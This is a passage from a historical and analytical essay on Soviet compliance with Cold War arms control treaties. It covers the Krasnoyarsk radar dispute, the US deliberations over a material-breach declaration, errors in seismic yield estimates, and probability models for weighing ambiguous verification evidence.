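Reagan's decision to end the American commitment to SALT II is hard to call proportionate to the charges. The Soviet excess over the launcher limit was small and disputed, and the SS-25 case depended partly on the size of a missile from the 1960s. The Federation had warned in 1984 that Soviet factories were better placed than American ones to exploit the end of the limits. But the American commitment was political and conditional, so Reagan could end it without proving a material breach. The ABM Treaty remained in force, and the Soviets continued building the Krasnoyarsk radar,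 which violated it.

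## 1986–1993: what the radar was for, and which charges held up

Soviet officials kept saying publicly that the radar would track objects in space. But Vitaly Katayev, who had conceded the breach in private, explained in his note of December 24, 1986 that the antenna faced across Soviet territory to cover a possible missile attack from the northeast. He added that Moscow had given the Americans numerous explanations about monitoring space, which they disputed. Because Katayev was writing for colleagues and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing violation, his note is strong evidence that some officials knew the public account was false almost three years before the government admitted it.

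The House voted 416–0 in May 1987 that the radar broke the treaty, as Reagan noted in his compliance report that December. In September 1987, the Soviet Union let three members of Congress and some of their staff tour the site. The Los Angeles Times observed that tours of secret Soviet military installations were virtually unheard of.

The visitors found two badly built, empty shells. According to *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, a 1990 study that defended the treaty, most floors had windows, the station relied on outside power, and nothing protected it from nuclear blast or electromagnetic pulse. Anthony Battista, a technical expert on the tour, said that if someone switched it on that day it would be an early-warning radar, and "not a very good one, either."

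The windows would be a serious flaw in a battle-management radar, but they matter less in an early-warning radar, which has done most of its job once it reports the attack. Builders can brick up windows, but they can't easily change a radar's operating frequency, which was reportedly about 150 megahertz, a wavelength of 2 meters. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) gives the receiving antenna of this type of radar as 80 meters across. A radar beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, so this beam would be about 25 kilometers wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometers. Moscow's actual battle-management radar used a wavelength of about a centimeter and a 16-meter receiving antenna, which gives a beam about 600 meters wide at the same distance. Both radars can locate a warhead more precisely than their beam widths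 suggest, but the Siberian one was poorly suited to guiding interceptors.

In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, halted construction. Washington wanted him to tear the buildings down.

### Was it a material breach?

Reagan's advisers all agreed that the radar was a serious violation, but they disagreed about whether to call it a material breach. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of a treaty. The United States could already respond in any way the ABM Treaty allowed, but declaring a material breach would also have let it suspend some or all of the treaty.

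*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* set out the choice for Reagan before a White House meeting on July 6, 1988. The treaty required a review every five years, and twenty senators had written to demand the declaration at the next one, due by October. The senators argued that the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar in the nationwide defense the United States had planned in 1969. They also thought the Soviet Union would not have given up six minutes of warning time unless it wanted the radar for battle management.

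The *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, published in the State Department's historical series Foreign Relations of the United States, record each adviser's position. Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci wanted the declaration, saying that verification was worthless without compliance and that if Reagan did not act on this radar, no later president would. An official made the same point to the press a few days later, in the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988): "If you don't call that radar a breach, you'll never call anything a breach."

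The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were opposed. General Robert Herres, speaking for the chiefs, said there could be no material breach until the radar began transmitting, because nobody would know its characteristics before then. Even afterward, he said, the United States would have time to respond while Soviet crews calibrated it. He accepted that the United States had lost some warning time because of the radar, but he didn't think it added much to Soviet potential: "They can break out without this radar."

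Supporters of the declaration replied that the Soviet Union had already gained something from the empty buildings, because Moscow had used up some of the construction time that was supposed to give the United States warning. Edwin Meese, the attorney general, compared the halt in construction to a burglar climbing back out of a window after he has already committed a crime. This is a good answer to Herres on the law, since the treaty forbade early steps toward a nationwide defense, but it doesn't address his point about military value.

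William Graham, Reagan's science adviser, tried to answer that point by arguing that the effect was cumulative. He agreed that the radar was not a problem on its own, but called it "part of a long series of problems." The United States had complained in 1981 and 1982 about other Soviet radars that the treaty permitted, because it thought they might be building toward a national defense. Graham also wanted to be free of the ABM Treaty, which he believed held back American research more than Soviet research. He didn't tell the meeting how much the series added to Soviet capability.

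The strongest objections were practical. Max Kampelman, a senior arms negotiator, called "material breach" magic words that would signal an intention to withdraw, which almost nobody present wanted. Paul Nitze thought the practical consequences would be "zero", because Moscow would use the Vienna Convention's procedures to delay the matter for years. John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state, argued that the existing pressure was working. Construction had stopped, and the radar was three or four years from completion.

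William Burns, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and James Baker, then secretary of the treasury, thought Moscow would see silence as weakness, especially as newspapers were already discussing whether to declare a breach. Powell's paper presented the concern that declaring a breach and then doing nothing might also signal weakness, and might make later action harder because the United States would seem to have accepted the breach. No agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and there was no response ready.

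Carlucci suggested declaring the breach first and working out the response with Congress. *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard* explained to Powell what was wrong with this. Reporters would ask what had changed at the site, and nothing had. They would then ask what the United States intended to do, and officials would end up listing what it would not do. Worse, senators might ask the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who might have to say that the chiefs did not consider the radar militarily significant in its current state. The three staff members also admitted that earlier attempts to agree on responses to Soviet violations had generally failed. They suggested keeping some old missile submarines in service.

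They advised Reagan to wait, and he postponed the declaration and told the Pentagon to prepare possible responses. On January 18, 1989, two days before he left office, he wrote in his diary that "We do not have time to change that to a 'Material Breach'", according to the *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States. After more than five years, the administration had still not agreed on a response to the clearest violation on its list. A smaller or more ambiguous violation would have been even harder to answer.

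### Moscow gives way

In late July 1988, Viktor Karpov of the Soviet Foreign Ministry offered to dismantle the radar in a way the United States could verify. In return, the United States would have to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, Karpov still denied any violation and said the station was for tracking "space objects".

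The condition was aimed at Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles, some of them in space. The ABM Treaty banned the development and testing of space-based defenses. In 1985 the administration announced that the ban covered only the technologies of 1972, which would have let the United States test newer ones such as lasers. Every American negotiator of the treaty except Nitze rejected the new reading. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department lawyer behind it, had to withdraw his claim that the Senate's ratification record supported him, and Congress barred the tests. The United States was therefore accusing Moscow of breaking the treaty while trying to loosen it. That doesn't excuse the radar, but it makes the Soviet demand for a firm American commitment easier to understand.

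The United States insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar "without further delay and without condition" (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988). The US delegation's instructions, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, were to record the American position at the review and not to negotiate over it. The Geneva meeting ended in failure on August 31. Afterward the United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood (*Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, Los Angeles Times).

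Gorbachev tried one more alternative that September, offering to turn the station into an international center for space research. A year later Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, met Baker, by then secretary of state, in Wyoming and agreed to dismantle it completely and without conditions. On October 23, 1989, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid, directly and openly violated the ABM treaty." The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* described the speech as a reversal of years of denials.

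American officials believed their firmness had worked. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020), a State Department review of 35 years of compliance reports, quotes the 1990 report's claim that an "uncompromising demand for strict adherence" was producing results. *The ABM Treaty and National Security* argues that Moscow would have had no reason to dismantle the radar if the United States had abandoned the treaty in response, as some officials wanted. Both accounts can be right, because Washington withheld the new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Gorbachev wanted while staying in the ABM Treaty, which he valued. But Gorbachev was also cutting military spending and admitting other Soviet mistakes, so it's hard to say how much the pressure achieved by itself.

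### Why the Soviet Union built it there

According to Podvig, the Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a planned network of early-warning stations. A lawful site would have been much farther north. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), draws on a book by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet experts who took part in arms control decisions. One possible site was Norilsk, in the Arctic, which had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. After long debate among officials, Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose the inland site. Savel'yev and Detinov wrote that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor" and that nobody at the time imagined the political trouble that would follow.

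Podvig writes that Moscow hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying the Krasnoyarsk radar as a space-surveillance radar. This description was partly true, since the station would certainly have tracked satellites as well as missiles.

Savel'yev and Detinov had some reason to make the decision look ordinary, since saving money is a less sinister motive than preparing for nuclear war. But the physical evidence supports their account, because the radar's tilt and frequency suited early warning and it filled a gap in the network. William Webster, the director of the CIA, gave Reagan a similar explanation at the July 1988 meeting, long before either man published. He said the Soviet Union needed to fill the gap and probably couldn't build on the periphery because it was "all wasteland up there". He added that American intelligence analysts still disagreed about whether the radar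 could also perform battle management.

The gap may not have been very dangerous. Podvig points out that the only American missiles able to exploit it were on Trident submarines in the Pacific, and these were unsuited to destroying Soviet missiles in a first strike. If he is right, the Soviet Union could have managed without the radar, yet it risked one of its most valuable treaties to save money on it.

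The Soviet Union acted in bad faith, but in a narrower way than Reagan's more hawkish advisers suspected. It broke a rule it understood and gave false explanations for years. There is no sign that it signed the treaty in 1972 intending to build this radar, which it approved seven years later. The evidence also doesn't show that the radar was part of a plan to defend the whole country. The leadership rejected that charge even in the secret memorandum of November 1987, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, which discussed giving the radar up. The signatories had little reason to lie in a private paper on negotiating strategy, although they may not have known everything the military planned.

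It is less clear who was lying. Shevardnadze implied that the military had misled the civilian leaders, and said they needed four years to "sort out matters with this station", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. This account is convenient for him, but Katayev had known about the breach by the end of 1986, and Shevardnadze signed the 1987 memorandum. He may have been deceived at first, but ignorance doesn't explain why his ministry was still denying the violation in July 1988.

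### What became of the other charges

The end of the Cold War gave Americans much better evidence about several charges on Reagan's list, and the results were mixed.

| Charge | Later evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Soviet admission in 1989 | Confirmed as a violation; built for early warning |
| Biological weapons program | Russian acknowledgment after the Soviet collapse | Confirmed |
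| SS-25 as a second new missile | No decisive new evidence | Still an American finding in 1993 |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Direct measurement at the Soviet test site in 1988 | Withdrawn in 1990 |
| Toxin weapons, or "yellow rain" | Conflicting explanations of the samples | Disputed |
| Preparation of a nationwide missile defense | Radars dismantled; no sign of mass production | Never established |

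The charge about biological weapons was the most serious one that proved correct. The Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons completely, and the United States had said in 1984 that the Soviet Union maintained an offensive program. Ford reports that Russia later acknowledged inheriting Soviet programs of offensive biological research and development. American officials still complained decades later that Russia had not shown whether it had destroyed all of this work or turned it to peaceful purposes.

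This supports the administration's argument that a government caught breaking one agreement may be hiding worse violations of another. But the radar didn't reveal the biological program. The United States suspected that program for other reasons, including a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which it traced to a Soviet biological weapons facility. General distrust of the Soviet government also made it easier to believe the charge about nuclear tests, which was wrong.

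The 1984 finding on biological weapons also included the charge that the Soviet Union had helped to make, supply and use toxins in Asia. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described attacks with a yellow substance that became known as yellow rain. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other critics argued that the yellow spots people had collected were bee droppings. The Russian acknowledgment doesn't settle that dispute, because it concerned research and development inside the Soviet Union. The evidence for the weapons program is much stronger than the evidence for yellow rain, although combining the two accusations in one finding made it look as if they had to be true or false together.

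The SS-25 charge held up without anything comparable to Shevardnadze's speech. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Hafemeister counts it with the radar among the most clear-cut violations that the United States still listed in 1993. His agreement carries some weight because Hafemeister, a physicist and former Senate arms control aide, was otherwise a sharp critic of the charges. But the violation had limited military importance. The Federation of American Scientists had pointed out in 1984 that SALT II would expire at the end of 1985 anyway, so the most Moscow could gain was a few years' head start on a second missile.

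### The error in the test yields

The United States could not place instruments at Soviet nuclear tests, so it estimated their size from seismic waves. The magnitude of the waves rises roughly with the logarithm of the explosion's yield:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

Here *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, *b* sets how fast magnitude rises with yield, and *a* depends on the local geology. Seismic waves lose less energy in the rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, than in the rock under Nevada, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude at Semipalatinsk. An analyst using a formula based on Nevada must first subtract a correction, known as the bias, from the Semipalatinsk magnitude.

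If the correction is too small by *d* units of magnitude, the analyst overestimates the yield by a factor of 10 to the power *d*/*b*. If *b* is 0.75 and the correction is too small by 0.15, the factor is about 1.58, so a lawful 100-kiloton test appears to be 158 kilotons, which is over the limit. The same error would affect every test at the site, so twenty apparent violations would be hardly better evidence of cheating than one.

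Hafemeister was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, when the government split three to three over the charge. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon's civilian leadership believed that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. They disagreed mainly about the size of the bias. Reagan broke the tie by again reporting a "likely" violation.

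In 1988 American scientists measured the yield of a nuclear explosion at Semipalatinsk using a method called CORRTEX, which did not rely on seismic waves recorded far away. They placed a cable in the ground near the device and measured how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable. The results supported the larger correction that the geophysicists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes had proposed, and President George H. W. Bush dropped the charge in 1990.

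Hafemeister believes politics influenced the 1987 decision, because an accusation of cheating made it easier to resist Gorbachev's call for a complete ban on nuclear tests. He was on the losing side of that decision, and the split among the agencies doesn't by itself prove his suspicion. But it shows how little Congress could learn from the word "likely", since three of the six agencies had rejected even a "probable" violation, and the direct measurements later supported them.

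### The missile defense that did not appear

The administration's boldest claim about cumulative effect was that several Soviet activities, taken together, might be preparation for a defense of the whole country. *The ABM Treaty and National Security* goes through the activities one by one and explains that by 1990 most had stopped or looked less alarming.

The charge about rapid reloading of interceptor launchers was especially weak. When the two countries negotiated the treaty, American intelligence thought existing Soviet launchers might reload in as little as 15 minutes, and the United States told Moscow that the ban would not require any changes to them. That made it hard to object to the two-hour reloads American intelligence later reported. Nobody had seen any reloading since 1983, and the Bush administration largely dropped the issue.

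The supposedly mobile radars were not very mobile. The larger type, known in the West as Flat Twin, took several months to set up on a prepared site, while American negotiators had reportedly considered a component mobile if it could move within about a week. The Soviet Union had set up only three Flat Twins and three of the smaller Pawn Shop radars, all in test areas, and by 1990 it had dismantled all but two.

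The dismantling itself led to a new accusation. In 1987 parts of a Flat Twin and an empty Pawn Shop container turned up near an electronics plant in Gomel, where the treaty did not allow ABM radars. The Soviet Union said it would use the parts in the civilian economy and invited American inspectors. The Reagan administration accepted but publicly accused it of a violation before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors reportedly found the radars in pieces, as Moscow had described, and Soviet workers later destroyed the parts. The administration still called it illegal deployment, though Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, compared the case to taking an American test radar back to its manufacturer and leaving it there in pieces.

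There was also little reason to think that Soviet air defenses could stop long-range American missiles. The SA-12, which had worried the Reagan administration most, reportedly hit its target only once in 20 tests against short-range missiles. The fastest of those targets flew only half as fast as the slowest American strategic missile. The Bush administration kept the charge that Soviet crews had probably tested air-defense radars "in an ABM mode", but it acknowledged no known violations under the definition both sides had agreed on in 1978. The charge depended on a broader definition that the United States had announced on its own in 1972.

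Bush's report of February 1990 nevertheless repeated that "the totality" of these activities suggested the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide defense. It also said that other Soviet steps and the dismantling of the Krasnoyarsk radar could change this judgment. If the individual activities were the reason for suspicion, their disappearance should have reduced it, but the main conclusion had barely changed.

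Pentagon officials were less worried. Herres told Congress in 1988 that the Pentagon was "not predicting that they are going to break out." A Pentagon spokesman said there was no evidence of mass production beyond what the permitted Moscow system needed, or of tests linking the smaller radars with the large early-warning ones. The organization running Reagan's missile defense program estimated that the Soviet Union would need until after 2000 to build a nationwide system with thousands of interceptors, even if it left the treaty at once.

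The lack of production lines and joint tests is the better evidence that the Soviets were not pursuing a nationwide defense in the late 1970s, because a serious program would have needed both well before it was ready. The dismantling of the radars in the late 1980s is weaker evidence, since Gorbachev might have canceled a plan he inherited. The Krasnoyarsk radar's low frequency, however, dates from its original design. Some Soviet officers may have hoped to keep the option open, but the activities the administration added together did not amount to a working program.

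### The comparison Congress asked for

In 1992 the Senate approved START, the treaty that reduced both countries' long-range nuclear forces. Condition Seven of its approval required the president to list the Soviet Union's violations of five nuclear arms agreements, list its acts of compliance, and compare the military significance of the two. Clinton sent Congress the resulting report in May 1993 with his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on Soviet Treaty Compliance* (Clinton, 1993).

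Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control for the Senate committee that wrote the condition, harshly criticized the report. It had 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on compliance and 1.3 on the comparison. The Senate had asked for a report on "Treaty Compliance and the Military Significance of Treaty Violations", but the executive branch dropped the second half of that title.

Hafemeister's best example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), under which the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads and the United States had removed 856 warheads. The report left out the Soviet totals, although the Senate committee had already published them. It described six violations, among them errors in Soviet data, missiles parked outside the declared boundaries of two sites, and a ten-day dispute over X-raying missiles as they left a factory. He thought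 these came mostly from sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and that none was militarily significant. The report assessed the overall balance in one sentence, which stated that the treaty's achievements had strengthened Western security.

One INF case raised a more serious question of trust. In 1990 the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, but it had not declared them during the negotiations, and the United States concluded that it had "negotiated in bad faith." The three countries had 72 of these missiles, about 4 percent of the number the Soviet Union destroyed. Hafemeister adds that American negotiators had avoided asking about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles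 that the United States operated jointly with West Germany. The concealment may have been deliberate, but it did little to offset what the treaty achieved.

The page counts are a crude measure of bias, since a disputed violation takes longer to explain than a missile cut up on schedule. But the Senate had asked for a comparison and did not get one. Hafemeister judged the radar a clear violation, but one with no military significance as an aid in shooting down American missiles. The Joint Chiefs had taken nearly the same view in 1988, when the radar was an unfinished shell.

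A proper comparison would have favored the agreements on the Senate's list by a wide margin. But it would have missed the most dangerous violation that later evidence confirmed, because that violation was of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Senate had not put on the list.

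## 1988–1992: standards for patterns of small violations, and how to weigh unclear evidence

The Senate's review of START in 1992 changed the official American standard for verifying treaties. Earlier officials had concentrated on cheating large enough to affect the military balance. Secretary of State James Baker told senators that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger.

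### From large violations to patterns

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) traces the older standard to the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations, which all wanted enough warning to respond to any militarily significant cheating. In the 1970s officials called this "adequate" verification. They had to apply it in April 1979, after the United States lost two listening posts in Iran that had monitored Soviet missile tests. The New York Times reported that Defense Secretary Harold Brown said it would take about a year to regain the ability to verify a new treaty adequately. He accepted the delay because he thought the Soviet Union would need several years to finish any work that might violate the treaty.

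Some people already worried about smaller steps. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a Heritage Foundation paper, focused on cumulative effect, warning that "incremental violations" could alter the military balance. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), by two Ohio State University researchers, focused more on intent. They saw no point in accusing the Soviet Union over technicalities, but they wanted the United States to watch for trends that would reveal a plan to abandon the treaty's limits.

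The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which Dewey described as a stricter test with more emphasis on on-site inspection. But the definition of effective verification that Paul Nitze gave the Senate in 1988, during the INF treaty hearings, was close to the older one. He wanted the United States to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit".

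By this standard, the Krasnoyarsk radar hardly mattered, because it gave the Soviet Union no real military benefit for the United States to deny. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) still find it understandable that the United States pursued the matter, because the radar cast doubt on other Soviet promises. They write that Nitze's standard guided the design of inspections, and that neither government would have ignored a smaller violation just because it fell below the threshold.

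Baker repeated Nitze's definition in 1992 and added, in a sentence Hafemeister quotes, that inspectors should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations", even if none of these yet threatened the United States.

This changed verification substantially. Under Nitze's standard, an inspector could disregard a violation that fell below the threshold. Under Baker's, someone had to record breaches that nobody would respond to individually and compare them over several years. Inspectors also had to be able to detect small breaches.

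Suppose inspectors have an independent 10 percent chance of noticing each small violation. If a country commits 20 violations, they have an 88 percent chance of noticing at least one, but only a 32 percent chance of noticing three or more, which is perhaps the fewest that anyone would call a pattern. With 50 violations, the chance of noticing at least three rises to 89 percent. *Verifying START*, an analysis from the time of the treaty, held that the United States should be able to detect "any recurring pattern of small violations." The word "any" is too strong, though the claim is plausible for a country that keeps cheating for years.

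Baker's sentence also left "pattern" undefined. American trucking rules use a similar phrase, "serious pattern," which the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's guidance *Question 1* (2020) defines as violations that are widespread and continuing, with no minimum number. This excludes an isolated lapse, but a company with a thousand trucks will probably have more widespread and continuing violations than a company with five, even if its drivers are more careful.

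START had the same problem because it gave both countries so many chances to make mistakes. Thomson (1992), in *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification*, counted 82 types of notification and 12 types of on-site inspection. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, a 2010 U.S. report on the later New START treaty, accepted that countries can fall short even when they are trying to comply, because some obligations are unclear or hard to carry out.

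The INF treaty had already produced a good example. It allowed the Soviet Union to carry missiles on their launchers only at repair or elimination sites, but Soviet crews also moved them that way between other places nearly 200 times, and notified the United States of the trips. The Soviet Union changed its practice after the two sides discussed it. The trips certainly formed a pattern, but they probably all followed from one reading of the rule, and a government that intended to cheat would have been unlikely to send notifications.

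### O'Neill's model of a single test

Baker's standard covers how to detect patterns, but not how to decide whether a pattern shows bad faith. Barry O'Neill, a political scientist at York University in Canada, had published a model the year before that helps with this. He was responding to Reagan officials such as Eugene Rostow, and he thought they were wrong to aim for verification that left as little ambiguity as possible.

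His model starts with the inspector's prior belief, meaning how likely the inspector thought cheating was before seeing the new evidence. This might come from the other government's history, its goals or its political culture. The inspector then needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the other side cheated than if it complied. The two combine most easily as odds:

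odds of cheating after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

An inspector with a prior of 30 percent starts at odds of 30 to 70. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 changes these to 60 to 70, or a probability of about 46 percent. A second inspector who started at 5 percent would end at about 10 percent after seeing the same evidence. The two inspectors still disagree, though neither has made a mistake. Much of the argument between Reagan's officials and their critics could have been a disagreement of this kind, since they had very different views of the Soviet Union before anyone photographed the radar.

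The inspector must also decide whether to accuse, and this depends on what errors would cost. Let *W* be the cost of accusing an innocent country and *M* the cost of staying silent about a guilty one. O'Neill's rule for accusing then simplifies to this:

accuse if the probability of cheating is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrong accusation would do three times as much harm as a missed violation, the inspector should accuse only when the chance of a violation is above 75 percent. If a missed violation would do three times as much harm as a wrong accusation, the threshold falls to 25 percent. So two officials who both believe there is a 46 percent chance of cheating can give opposite advice, because one who values the treaty highly will want to wait and one who thinks it is worth little will want to accuse.

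A likelihood ratio like this helps only with disputes about facts. O'Neill compared twelve American charges from 1987 with the Arms Control Association's replies and found that six disputes were mainly factual, such as the size of nuclear tests. Two were mainly about wording, such as what counted as a "rapid" reload, and two involved both. Better satellites would not have settled what "rapid" meant, but clearer treaties can help with disputes about wording. START contained 124 definitions, according to Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*.

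So far this is ordinary probability. O'Neill added that the prior depends on how good the inspections are, because the other government knows about them too. Better inspections make cheating riskier, so the inspector should expect less of it.

In his main example, a country that cheats and escapes accusation gains an amount *A*, which lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The country knows *A* but the inspector doesn't. If the inspector accuses a cheat, the cheat loses 1. Complying is worth 0. If *f* is the chance that the inspector accuses a cheat, then cheating pays when

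*A*(1 − *f*) > *f*, or equivalently *A* > *f* / (1 − *f*)

With a weak test, *f* is about 32 percent, so the country cheats if *A* is above 0.47. With a better test, *f* rises to about 47 percent, and the country cheats only if *A* is above 0.88. O'Neill assumes that every value of *A* is equally likely, so the chance of cheating falls from 53 to 12 percent.

| | Weak test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
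| Chance of a guilty signal if the country cheated | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of a guilty signal if it complied | 20% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a guilty signal | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Chance of cheating before the test | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of cheating after a guilty signal | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of cheating after an innocent signal | 50% | 3% |

The better test gives much stronger evidence, yet after a guilty signal the inspector is less sure that the country cheated. The test is usually right, which is a good reason to believe the signal, but few countries would dare to cheat against it, which is a good reason to doubt the signal. In this example the two reasons balance exactly, and the inspector accuses after only about 62 percent of guilty signals.

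The inspections still help despite this uncertainty. There is far less cheating than before, and an innocent signal is now informative, whereas under the weak test it left the inspector's estimate at 50 percent. O'Neill concluded that a government should judge inspections by whether they deter violations and reduce false alarms, not by how easy they make its decisions.

He also found that better inspections could slightly increase cheating. In a second example, an improved test cuts the rate of false accusations from 24 to 10 percent, while the rate of correct accusations barely changes, from 46.7 to 46.2 percent. The chance that the country cheats rises from 12.5 to 14.3 percent. Both sides still prefer the new test because it produces fewer false accusations.

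The weakest assumption here is that the inspector's accusation harms a cheat. If it doesn't, cheating is worth trying whenever there is any chance of getting away with it. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, argue that Krasnoyarsk was a similar case. The Soviet Union could expect American satellites to find the radar, but built it anyway because it assumed it could tolerate the American response. An analyst who assumed that Moscow would never dare to build something so visible would have been wrong.

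The Senate's 2010 report makes a related criticism, that Nitze's definition covers catching a violation in time but not deterring it. The criticism is fair, but an inspector can't easily measure deterrence. If no violations turn up, the inspections may have deterred cheating, or the other country may never have wanted to cheat.

### Six weak pieces of evidence

O'Neill's model covers a single test that combines all the inspector's intelligence into one result. The Reagan administration had a list of charges, many of them individually weak. The model can be extended to such a list, but the extension and the figures that follow are not O'Neill's.

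The extension requires every item to be evidence for the same claim, such as that the Soviet government had a policy of breaking agreements when it suited it. The items must also be independent, meaning that if the inspector already knew whether the country had such a policy, learning about one item would not change the probability of the next. The inspector can then multiply the likelihood ratios together.

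Suppose an inspector has six items of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each is weak alone, but if they are independent, their combined ratio is 2⁶, or 64. If all six depend on the same satellite, informant or formula, and would all be wrong if it was wrong, the inspector has one piece of evidence repeated six times, and the combined ratio is still 2.

| How the six items are related | Starting from 30% | Starting from 5% |
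|---|---|---|
| All independent | 96% | 77% |
| Two independent groups of three | 63% | 17% |
| All from one shared source | 46% | 10% |

Someone who wrongly treats six charges as independent can therefore go from mild suspicion to near certainty without justification. The American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests went wrong this way, because a single error in the seismic correction inflated all of them. But when the charges are independent, the table supports the administration's basic idea that weak evidence can add up to a strong case, even for someone who began by trusting the Soviet Union.

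Adding up evidence of violations is different from adding up the gains from them. Six thefts of one kilogram of plutonium each amount to six kilograms, whether or not the same person committed them all. But if one unreliable witness reports all six thefts, the reports together are little stronger as evidence than a single report.

Supporters of arms control made the same mistake in the other direction. The Mershon Center paper argued that the Soviet Union would have to hide a new weapon through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 percent chance of noticing each stage, it said, the chance of missing all four was 6 percent. That is correct if the four chances are independent. But American intelligence missed the early construction at Krasnoyarsk because it wasn't looking there, and a gap in coverage like that could hide several stages at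 once. In the worst case it would hide all four together, and the chance of missing them all would be 50 percent.

The Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2008) contains a similar calculation. It lists six things a country would have to do to hide a nuclear test, such as trapping the radioactive gas and concealing the digging. With a 90 percent chance of success at each, the country would have about a 50 percent chance of hiding one test and a 15 percent chance of hiding three. The figure for three tests is probably too low on these assumptions, because a crew that had hidden one test would know more about how to hide the next. But the article reasonably argues that a new nuclear state would be unlikely to manage 90 percent at each task.

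### How many things did the inspectors check?

Even six independent items can mislead if someone has picked them out of a much larger number. Suppose inspectors check an innocent country's compliance with 100 treaty provisions, and each check has a 5 percent chance of raising a false suspicion. On average, the checks will raise five false suspicions, and the chance that they will raise none is less than 1 percent.

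Suppose also that a cheating country would trigger a suspicion on 10 percent of the provisions, which gives each suspicion a likelihood ratio of 2, as before. If the inspectors report only their six suspicions, a reader who started with a 30 percent probability of cheating would go to 96 percent. But the inspectors also found nothing wrong with 94 provisions, and each clean result is slightly more likely if the country is honest (95 percent) than if it is cheating (90 percent). The 94 clean results and 6 suspicions have a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.4, so the reader should go down from 30 percent to about 15 percent. An honest country would produce about five suspicions and a cheating one about ten, so finding six is mild evidence of honesty.

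That result depends on how the country would cheat. A government might keep 99 provisions and break the one that matters most. The clean results would then provide little evidence about the violation, just as Soviet compliance with missile limits provided little evidence about Soviet biological weapons. Clean results are most useful against the claim that a country habitually breaks its agreements, which is roughly what the phrase "pattern of noncompliance" suggested.

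The rate of false suspicions is essential to this calculation, but official descriptions often left it out. In 1979 Harold Brown explained that American intelligence rated its confidence in verification by the chance of detecting a violation, with 90 percent or more counting as "high confidence." O'Neill pointed out that a government could score perfectly on this scale by accusing the other side every time, though the treaty would then collapse.

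More thorough inspections can also make a list longer without any change in the other country's behavior. In O'Neill's example, a government that used to complain about too many missiles gets better surveillance and starts complaining about the missiles' details. Baker's standard encourages inspectors to look for smaller breaches, so officials who adopt it should expect to find more.

A list of violations therefore means little unless its compilers also report how many obligations they checked, how many checks found nothing wrong, and how often their methods raise false suspicions. They should also say which items rely on the same source or assumption. The Senate asked for some of this in 1992. In the report behind Condition Seven, the committee requested the total number of inspections and notifications that had gone smoothly and the number that had run into difficulties. According to Hafemeister,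 the executive branch's reply left out the required information on inspections.

Researchers can make this mistake too. Koch, Scheber and Guthe studied Germany after the First World War, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea, and concluded that authoritarian governments are more likely to break agreements. But all four had broken agreements, and the study doesn't compare them with countries that complied. They acknowledge that their sample may be skewed, but reply that agreements nobody violated are very rare. That may be true, but it doesn't show which kinds of government violate agreements more.

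### The case for answering early

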